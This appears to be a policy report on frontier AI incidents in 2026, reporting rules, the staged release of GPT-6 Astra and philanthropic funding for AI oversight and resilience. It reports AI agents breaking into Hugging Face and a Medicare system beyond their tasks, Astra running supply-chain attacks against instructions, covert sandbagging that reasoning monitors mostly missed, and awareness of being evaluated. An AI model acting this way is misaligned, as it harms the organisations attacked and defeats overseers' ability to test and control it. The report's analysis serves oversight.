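Outside investigators depended on the developer too. OpenAI had CrowdStrike, a security company, check its main findings, and it worked with METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour. The nonprofits published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. A funder can pay such groups so they do not rely on the developer's money, but they still need the developer's records.

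Outsiders can spread the lessons quickly even with limited access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on 27 July, six days after OpenAI came forward, and hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed it. The Australian government released its review's 18 recommendations but not the findings, so other agencies cannot check whether they share the same weakness.

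### Duties to report

California and the European Union already require developers to report some AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for the EU reports.

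| Rule | What the developer must report | Time allowed after it becomes aware |
|---|---|---|
| California | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Any other "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
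| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Neither set of rules fits the two cases well. Most parts of California's definition require death, injury or a catastrophe. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the July attack qualifies, but the Medicare intrusion almost certainly does not. The EU's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the July attack better. However, the AI Act governs models on the European market, and it is less clear whether it applies to an unreleased research model.

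Both sets of rules also require the report to go to a regulator, and neither by itself requires the developer to tell the organisation its model broke into. Ordinary data-breach laws usually put the duty to report on the organisation that held the data, which can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

Australia may close part of this gap. Its review said the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted every recommendation and plans a new regulator, but had not yet set a deadline for companies to report. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they support a duty to report, according to *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*, an article on a Romanian news site.

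HeadTopics expects companies that report on time to get some protection from penalties. This makes sense because a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company nothing to gain from searching its old records, and OpenAI would not have found the Medicare intrusion without such a search. A law should therefore also require developers to keep records of their agents' activity and review them regularly.

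Police investigations are a weak substitute for a duty to report incidents. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hugging Face did contact law enforcement, before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

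### What money can buy

Developers should pay for their own records, alarms and on-call staff, because these are part of the cost of running dangerous tests. Laws and audits can make them do so, and that work is part of oversight. Donors can add more by helping the organizations that incidents affect.

A reporting desk would give every developer one number to call and keep current contacts for hospitals, utilities and public agencies. Staffing it day and night takes about five people, including holiday cover, which comes to $750,000 a year at $150,000 each. Many countries already have a national cyber agency that could run the desk for less, so a donor should ask the agency first.

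Exercises are cheaper. An organiser could send an agency a realistic warning in the middle of the night and measure how long it takes to reach someone with authority to shut down the affected system. One such test would probably have exposed the problem with the Medicare mailbox. Including a developer in the exercise would also show whether its staff know whom to call.

Hugging Face hired forensic specialists and had the hardware to run a large model itself. A rural hospital lacks these resources, so response teams are worth sharing. A regional team could keep a tested open-weight model ready and bring it to any organisation that needs it.

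Containment plans list which credentials to replace, which services can go offline and which outside companies to phone. The outside companies are easy to forget, but the July agents used an account at one company to store stolen material and a poorly protected application hosted by another to launch attacks. A victim trying to cut them off might have had to reach both.

Founders Pledge's $156,770 grant to the Center for a New American Security funds research on such plans, including how the American government could recognise early "AI warning shots" and work with companies on containment. Founders Pledge promised recommendations for policymakers and later updates on the grant's impact, but its announcement describes only planned work. At the salary assumed above, the money covers about one researcher for a year. A good test of the grant is whether an agency changes a procedure because of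 it. An obvious first candidate, from the Medicare case, is connecting tip-off mailboxes to a staffed security centre, which would cost agencies very little.

### If there were no developer to call

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know whether the attacker had used a commercial model or an open-weight one. If the attacker had used an open-weight model, Hugging Face could still have done most of what it did, because it had found the intrusion and started repairs before OpenAI came forward. But it would have had no one to confirm the source or switch off the agents, and the agents could have returned with new credentials.

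Australia would have been much worse off if a criminal running a downloaded model had carried out the Medicare intrusion. The government learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI kept records, searched them and eventually sent an email. A criminal would have done none of this, and the flaw might have stayed open for years. Most small utilities and hospitals are closer to Services Australia's position than to Hugging Face's.

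Reporting duties would help little here. The EU's rules cover developers of the most capable open-weight models, but a developer cannot report what strangers do with copies on their own machines. The person running the agent can still be held legally responsible if police can find them, and a cloud company can shut down machines that an attacker rents once a victim supplies evidence, but both take time. Hugging Face found that the July agents' control system moved itself between public services, so closing one account would not have been enough. A cloud company also cannot shut down hardware that the attacker owns.

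There may not be long to prepare. If open-weight models continue to lag by the four to seven months that AISI measured for cyber skills, they will match GPT-5.6 Sol around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, though they may take longer to match the research model behind most of the July attack. Before then, donors would do best to pay for monitoring at organisations that cannot now detect intruders themselves. Monitoring would help against AI agents from any source and against ordinary thieves.

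## What oversight of frontier developers still achieves: the staged release of GPT-6 Astra

Defenders have those few months to prepare because the newest models are still closed, which lets governments and outside experts press developers to test, restrict or delay them. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows what this pressure can achieve and how much depends on the developer's cooperation.

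### From warning to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy on what safeguards its most dangerous models need. A model reaches Critical, the highest level for cyber ability, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

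OpenAI gave the first warning about Astra on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, the company had concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said it would test the model with government agencies and safety organisations. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the July attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, as another reason to strengthen safeguards during training.

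The Critical rating followed on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the July attack and held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work. Vetted defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, shows that with standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

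### What outsiders tested

Several outside groups tested Astra before its release. The table gives one result each from four of them, as reported in the system card.

| Evaluator | What it measured | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, a security company | Attacks on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 challenges solved | 34 of 226 | No successful attack on a fully hardened target |
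| AISI | Length of maths task (in human time) that the model solves half the time without writing out its reasoning | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes | Astra may have seen some problems in training |
| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI | False data labels in a simulated research task | 0.17% of runs | 36% of runs | Only three days of testing |
| SecureBio | Refusal of harmful biology requests | 82.9% | 66.2% | Astra also refused more harmless requests |

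Irregular's result doesn't fit well with the Critical rating, which is about hardened targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any in the top category. OpenAI based the rating partly on work by its own experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser. Astra succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours against the official one. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI has sensibly withheld the products' names because some systems may remain unpatched, but this means outsiders have to trust the result.

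AISI's hacking tests produced the outside finding that should most worry readers of the system card. In difficult simulated challenges, Astra carried out complete supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others install, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. OpenAI's own earlier test used a different simulation, built from the July incident, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of runs and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

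Clearer instructions made this behaviour much rarer. According to the system card, Astra showed it in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out access more explicitly. Neither rate predicts how often Astra would attack real targets, because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated. But a model can evidently pass a test based on the last incident and fail a slightly different one, which is a good reason to have someone other than the developer write some of the tests.

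OpenAI deserves credit for including AISI's main findings in the system card on release day. Six days later it added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the card's claims still go beyond the evidence, and that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, and Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

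Several claims that mattered to the release are still supported only by OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI says its monitoring can rapidly contain unauthorised actions, that its security controls protect the model's weights, and that the safeguards its public products had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Four private companies looked for ways past Astra's safeguards and found none that were serious by OpenAI's criteria, but the system card does not name the companies. OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient after reading an internal report, and the public has only a summary of it.

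### Early warning

Oversight of a model like Astra can provide early warning of capabilities that will later spread, give defenders more time, protect the weights from theft and control the systems developers run internally. These benefits last for different lengths of time once a capability starts to spread.

A later AISI test shows how a warning can reach defenders. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. These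 results give OpenAI's Critical rating some of the outside support it lacked in September, though a setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended.

In response to the result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them, and practise responding to incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also told them to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The NCSC's Peter Haigh acknowledged that none of these measures was new. He also warned that the test did not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team.

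The warning could have come sooner. AISI published it two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, although the prime minister had seen the findings earlier, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had tested a pre-release version, so an agreement to publish a short warning on release day might have given defenders two more weeks.

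Early warning keeps more of its value than most other benefits of oversight once similar capabilities spread to other models. A company that disconnects an old server because of AISI's result is safer from Astra and from any open-weight model that later matches it. In a smaller example from biology, a version of Astra without its biological safeguards gave the first answer to earn full marks on SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening. SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would work efficiently or reliably, but screening developers now know what to prepare for.

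Running these tests costs much less than designing them. Successful GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, so 12 runs cost roughly $2,000. After five months of work on the network, AISI now has to make it harder. Extra money for evaluators would therefore do more if spent on salaries for people who can build tests than on computing credits.

Evaluations also depend on models performing as well as they can. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. Astra did so only when instructed, but if a future model did so unprompted, its evaluators might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

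### Time for defenders

The August finding delayed Astra by at most 27 days, the time between OpenAI's first warning and the release. The restrictions on cyber work can give defenders more time, but only until people can download an equally capable model. If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for cyber skills also applies to Astra, such a model will be available between January and April 2027. Defenders would then have about five to eight months from the August warning.

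The 27-day delay held back open-weight models at Astra's level by somewhere between zero and 27 days, so the full 27 days should not automatically be added to the lag. A rival that relies on its own research will reach Astra's level on the same date whenever OpenAI releases Astra, but a later release delays a rival that trains its model on Astra's answers, because it cannot start until it has access. The delay also kept Astra itself from attackers while OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

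Five to eight months is enough time for some defenders to do a lot. PHP's developers took 67 days to fix a critical flaw after confirming it, which would have left several months to get the fix installed. Hospitals that take 491 days on average to patch a flaw would have been about a third to a half of the way through. Restricting a model helps such organisations only if someone uses the time to speed up their patching.

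The restrictions may also fail before an open-weight equivalent appears. OpenAI expects that any model of this kind will have some prompts that defeat its safeguards on a wide range of requests, and tries to make them hard to find. Once an equivalent appears, attacks could become cheaper as well as easier, since the open-weight models in AISI's comparisons cost less to run.

For each capability, this benefit lasts until the capability spreads. It starts again with the next closed model that can do something new, as long as developers keep restricting new models and stay ahead.

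### Keeping the weights from thieves

A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to wait for a rival to build an equivalent, and can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Suppose an open-weight equivalent will appear six months after a model's release. If the theft happened on release day, defenders would lose all six months they had to prepare, and if it happened five months later, they would lose one. They would lose more than six if it happened before release, because developers have their best models for some time before the public does.

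Securing the weights is therefore most valuable for the newest models, including unreleased ones. It does not limit capabilities that anyone can already download, but without it, a single theft could undo every decision to delay or restrict a release.

OpenAI says it has encrypted Astra's saved weights, tightened access to them and added controls to detect attempts to copy them out. That description is too general for an outsider to judge whether the measures would stop a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish the details, so auditors who can see them in confidence should make that judgment.

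### Controlling systems inside the labs

Controls on what developers run internally lose the least value as capable models spread. The July attack came from a company's own tests, and the model that did most of it had never been released to customers, so rules about release would not have prevented it. Publicly available open-weight models do not make a developer's newest model any safer, and the newest model is likely to be more capable than they are.

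OpenAI now requires models based on Astra to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them widely. It also monitors all work in which these models use tools, and alerts people who can stop the work. Only OpenAI can install these controls. A donor who worries mainly about loss of control should put a high value on making sure they work.

The monitoring depends heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and that reasoning is becoming less informative. When AISI gave Astra instructions about how its reasoning should read, Astra followed them in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can also do much more without writing anything down. AISI did not test whether Astra can evade monitors, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitors. OpenAI says it would soon have much less confidence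 in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour if the decline continued in future models.

Evaluators need controls of their own. AISI has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its routine cyber tests, and says it still needs to make its testing more secure.

### Promises that companies can change

OpenAI delayed and restricted Astra under its own policy, which it can change. Anthropic has already loosened a similar policy. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The promise therefore no longer applies when the company is under the most pressure to neglect safety.

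Agreements between companies and governments can be weak too. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). None of the Chinese companies that lead in open-weight models signed it.

Government testers have still found real problems through voluntary cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's experts found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have exploited them to take control of that computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI had given CAISI early access to the product, which CAISI had no power to require.

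A newer pledge would give outsiders much better access. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in its operations, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Apollo had three days with Astra, while an embedded evaluator could follow a model through months of training and read the internal safeguards report. The value of the pledge depends on details such as who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. Philanthropic money could help pay the evaluators, but only if the company lets them in.

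### What the law can require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect the weights from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million.

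These powers apply to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, but they are only months old, and a developer can avoid them by staying out of the European market. The Commission also cannot recall weights that have already been downloaded, although the threat of a fine may influence what the developer releases next.

Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers. Audits are well suited to the gaps in the Astra case because an auditor could examine the encryption of the weights, or time the response to a staged alarm, without publishing anything useful to an attacker. They would add little if auditors only confirmed that a company had followed its own policy, since the company could weaken the policy before the audit. Funders who want the law to work could train auditors and develop auditing standards.

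### Governing developers of open-weight models

Before publishing a model's weights, an open-weight developer has the same choices as OpenAI. It can test the model, leave dangerous material out of the training data, and offer the model as an online service first to see how people misuse it. The argument for resilience tends to treat open-weight models as beyond anyone's control, but that is true only of the published copies. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro the week before its weights came out, so at least one leading developer already leaves some time when a model could be tested before its weights are published.

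There are also fairly few developers to persuade, because training a model near the frontier is still expensive. Some have already accepted obligations. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's severe risks below a set threshold. The EU's rules for the most capable models also cover open-weight ones. Governments do not need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download, as CAISI and AISI showed with Kimi K3.

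By Raschka's count, the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93 if every foreign developer had held back its weights. The extra 84 days, a rough estimate of what restraint could gain, are about three times the longest the August finding could have delayed Astra. But every foreign developer with a better open-weight model than the best American one would have had to agree, since a single refusal could have removed some or all of the gain. A developer that has signed no commitments and offers nothing in Europe may see little reason to agree.

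Holding back weights would also deprive defenders of useful tools such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack.

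## How philanthropic funders have moved since 2024

Philanthropists fund some of the outside testing of models like Astra, as well as DNA screening and sewage sequencing. Published figures look more like general growth in their giving than a shift from oversight to resilience, although the largest new funder has disclosed too little for anyone to be sure. A shift would have steadily increased the share going to biosecurity and cyber defence. Funding would have grown in all areas together if philanthropists had only become richer or more worried about AI.

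Funders also report money at different stages. A pledge is a public promise of a total, often without a date. An approval, or commitment, is a decision to fund a particular organisation, sometimes for several years. A payment is cash that the organisation has received. By late 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had pledged $25 billion, approved $1 billion and paid several hundred million dollars. Comparing one funder's pledge with another's payments can therefore be very misleading.

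### Coefficient Giving

The most useful accounts come from Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

In 2024 Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and $30 million to biosecurity. In 2025 it committed $351 million and $65 million. Both budgets slightly more than doubled, so biosecurity's share of the combined total barely changed, from about 15% to about 16%.

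The 2026 figures are harder to compare because they cover different periods. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion to its AI work over the whole year, and had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity by the time of the post in early September. On those figures, biosecurity's share would have fallen to 13%. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace, they would reach about $217 million by the end of December, or 18% of the total. But grants don't arrive at a steady pace. In August alone Coefficient committed $352 million to AI work, as much as in all of 2025. One more large grant on either side could move the share by several points.

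Neither budget includes a figure for governance or policy. Coefficient funds that work, and recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy grantmaking in Washington, but the post gives no total, so these numbers don't show whether Coefficient's spending on oversight has risen or fallen. "Security" is also ambiguous. It could cover protecting a developer's model weights from theft, which is part of oversight, or protecting a hospital's records, which is resilience.

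Coefficient's public database is incomplete, so subtraction does not solve the problem. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from a platform for charitable grants, totals the database's entries. For 2025, they come to $324.3 million in Coefficient's main AI fund, less than the $351 million Coefficient says it committed to only part of the subject. The gap is wider for 2026. By November, the database listed about $287 million across two funds and omitted Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever.

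That grant gives $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving also lists more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, and $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. These commitments total about $308 million. Coefficient's yearly total may count a multi-year grant in full in the year it is committed, although Epoch AI's grant, for example, averages only about $23 million a year.

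About $240 million of the $308 million supports technical research. Very little of the total pays directly for oversight, though some supports it indirectly. Redwood helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Epoch AI's measurements help governments judge how fast capabilities are spreading. None of the money pays for a water utility's repairs or a sewage laboratory's supplies. In this part of Coefficient's portfolio, resilience mostly competes for money with alignment research.

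The argument about diffusion applies less directly to alignment research than to oversight. A government that watches three companies loses some of its control when a fourth catches up, but the fourth company can also adopt alignment training methods. A donor who wants to move money from alignment research to resilience therefore needs a further reason. One might be that developers of open-weight models will ignore these methods, or that users will undo their effects after downloading the model.

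Coefficient has at least given more to biosecurity than it planned. Its staff had expected to give more than $100 million in 2026 and passed $150 million with almost four months to go. Useful projects can still go unfunded, though. In the same year, Commec, the free DNA-screening tool, had no money for its next year. Coefficient expects to keep refusing good proposals so that its staff can concentrate on the ones they think matter most.

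### Other established funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants, according to Manifund. Of that, about 86% was for AI and 7% for biosecurity, based on the work each recipient does. Some recipients work on several subjects, so AI's share could be anywhere from 82% to 89%, depending on how they are counted.

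SFF's main round in 2026 recommended $63.13 million, over 80% more than in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from a new donor, Moskovitz, who is funding $29.03 million. Tallinn is funding the other $34.10 million, about the same as the whole 2025 total. SFF divided the round into tracks for freedom, fairness and general work, so its totals do not show how much went to biosecurity. The freedom track received $31.22 million, although SFF had expected to recommend only $2 million to $4 million there.

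Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. SFF is also offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier developers, aimed at dangers such as leaks and agents escaping from test environments. At least one long-standing funder is therefore still putting new money into oversight.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. It has taken down a page that set a target of $200 million for 2026, but it still expects to direct much more than in 2025. Its funds with public pages cover frontier AI and nuclear weapons policy, not biosecurity. Longview mostly recommends grants that others make, so some of its money may also be counted in other funders' totals.

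Governance money from smaller funders has grown too. The Astralis Foundation raised and distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months and planned to reach about $100 million in 2026 alone. It supports AI safety and governance in Europe and Asia, and is considering work on oversight of AI companies. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its causes, and AI governance is its only named AI programme.

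The Hewlett Foundation, which has funded cyber policy for more than a decade, has made the clearest new commitment to resilience of any older foundation. In July 2026 it announced a five-year, $100 million initiative on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). One part will help defend power grids, water systems, hospitals and sources of public information against threats that use AI. Another will reduce the security risks of new technologies while safeguards are still feasible, and a third will help governments write rules for these technologies.

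Hewlett has not said how it will divide the money. If each part received a third, infrastructure defence would get less than $7 million a year, enough for about 45 of the shared water-security specialists described earlier. Some of the $100 million may also fund existing work that Hewlett would have supported anyway. Before the initiative, Hewlett announced $10 million in exploratory grants in February to institutions including Stanford's Hoover Institution, with another $10 million planned for 2026.

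BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, offers a smaller sign of interest in resilience. It gives $20,000 to $200,000 to people starting new projects. In November 2026, the ten projects it listed for people to take on were all in biosecurity, although it said AI safety projects would follow.

### The OpenAI Foundation's billions

The OpenAI Foundation could by itself change how funding is divided between causes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's latest tax filing, which puts its assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025. About $140.2 billion of that was equity in OpenAI and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

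The OpenAI Foundation's grants have grown from a very low base. It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). About a quarter of that went to AI safety, with $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million, nearly all of it to 208 community nonprofits.

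The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge dates from October 2025 and covers disease research and AI resilience. The Foundation has not published a split between the two or a deadline for spending the money. In March 2026, Taylor promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it would invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community work. Spending on disease research and resilience counts towards the $25 billion. At $1 billion a year, the pledge would take at least 25 years to fulfil, though the Foundation will presumably give more each year as it hires staff.

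By late September, the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to a report by the news site Inside Philanthropy that Manifund cites. The Foundation's $1 billion goal counts approved agreements, not cash paid, according to the same report. The Foundation met that goal early, and by early December it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of it.

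Even so, the Foundation gives away a small part of its wealth. American law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. This rule does not cover the OpenAI Foundation, which is not a private foundation, but 5% of $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. Don Howard, who leads the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the early community grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for an organisation with OpenAI's resources, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Foundation's best defence is that its wealth is in shares, which it has to turn into cash before it can make grants. A new foundation also needs time to find good projects.

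### What its resilience grants pay for

So far the Foundation has announced more money for disease research than for resilience. In April it announced $100 million for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for open scientific datasets and named several recipients. One will test how well AI can predict the way drugs spread through the body. These may be excellent grants, but they are part of the $25 billion, so not all of that sum is money for AI safety.

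In June, Zaremba said the OpenAI Foundation was working to finalise more than $130 million for resilience, which remains the only published total. The promised details have not followed. On 1 October, Zaremba's June essay was still the latest item on resilience linked from the Foundation's front page. Manifund reported on 1 November that the Foundation had not published a list of the grants, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

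The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), posted on 1 October, names all 163 recipients of a $50 million round for local nonprofits. The Foundation may have good reasons to be more cautious about naming resilience grantees. Some agreements may be unfinished, and naming a group that is repairing a vulnerable system could help an attacker. But publishing totals for each area would not create that danger. For now, outsiders have to rely on disclosures from recipients such as SecureBio, which reported a $17.2 million grant. If that grant belongs to the June batch, it accounts for about 13% of the $130 million.

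The Foundation has also changed what it includes under resilience. In March Taylor listed children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. By June Zaremba had added cyber defence. He also described the economic effects of AI as part of the wider resilience agenda, although the Foundation runs that work as a separate programme.

If the OpenAI Foundation split $130 million equally among its four areas, only $65 million would go to biological and cyber defence. Another $32.5 million would go to model safety, which is partly oversight. A growing "resilience" budget at the Foundation could therefore increase funding for oversight. Because the Foundation has pledged $25 billion, how it defines resilience could matter more than all the other funders' decisions. A tenth of that pledge would pay for more than 11 years of Coefficient's biosecurity grants at their 2026 pace.

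Zaremba comes closer than any other large funder to announcing a change of priorities. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought AI would benefit society mainly if someone solved technical alignment, and that he and his colleagues now see that as only part of the answer. His plans for cyber defence focus on important organisations with few resources, because large companies can pay for their own security. Earlier sections suggest that money would do the most good there. But he still calls work on model safety critical, and he is adding these plans to it without proposing to cut it.

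### Money tied to an AI company

The Foundation's wealth depends on the success of OpenAI, the company whose risks it is helping society prepare for. If a new law or a damaging report reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.67 billion on the end-of-2025 figures, more than it approved in grants in its first eight months of large-scale giving. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) explains that the Foundation also receives additional shares when the company reaches a valuation milestone, which strengthens its incentive to protect OpenAI's value.

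The same people also help run both organisations. Taylor chairs both boards. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI, and in March Fortune (2026) described him as one of a handful of co-founders still working there.

This could distort the field even if nobody acts dishonestly. A better respirator protects a nurse regardless of who paid for it. The danger is that such a funder would avoid other worthwhile projects. Suppose it can choose between two equally promising grants, one to buy respirators and one to support a campaign for a law that delays dangerous models by three months. Only the law would reduce OpenAI's sales. Over hundreds of decisions, even a slight preference for the respirators could leave the campaign without money. Resilience is a convenient cause for any AI company, because it requires other organisations to change and lets the company keep releasing models.

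Recipients may also become cautious. A research group with a $2 million budget that accepts another $8 million a year from the Foundation depends on it for 80% of its income. Its director would have to think hard before criticising OpenAI, even if nobody at the Foundation mentioned the subject.

One reply is that the OpenAI Foundation formally controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved this arrangement in 2025. In principle the Foundation could use its control to slow OpenAI down, which would probably do more for safety than any grant. But its board has to balance overseeing the company against benefiting from its growth, and no one can tell from the board's formal powers how it will do so. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021, joined the board. He brings expertise and some independence from the company,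 though he is only one member.

A stronger reply is to let someone else choose the recipients. In February OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI set up. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, AISI selects projects through its existing process, and OpenAI says its money does not influence the choice. The extra money pays for more of the proposals that AISI has already approved. This protects the choice of individual projects well, but it does less to protect the overall direction of funding, because OpenAI still decided to support alignment research rather than, say, lawyers who work on AI company liability.

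Contracts can protect a recipient's freedom to publish, as SecureBio says its grant does. Funders can also avoid pushing their own products, as the OpenAI Foundation does by letting its community grantees use any company's AI tools or none. The same rule would be valuable in cyber defence, where a grant could otherwise turn a utility into an OpenAI customer. OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak programme has this problem, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) attributes the commitment to the company, not the Foundation.

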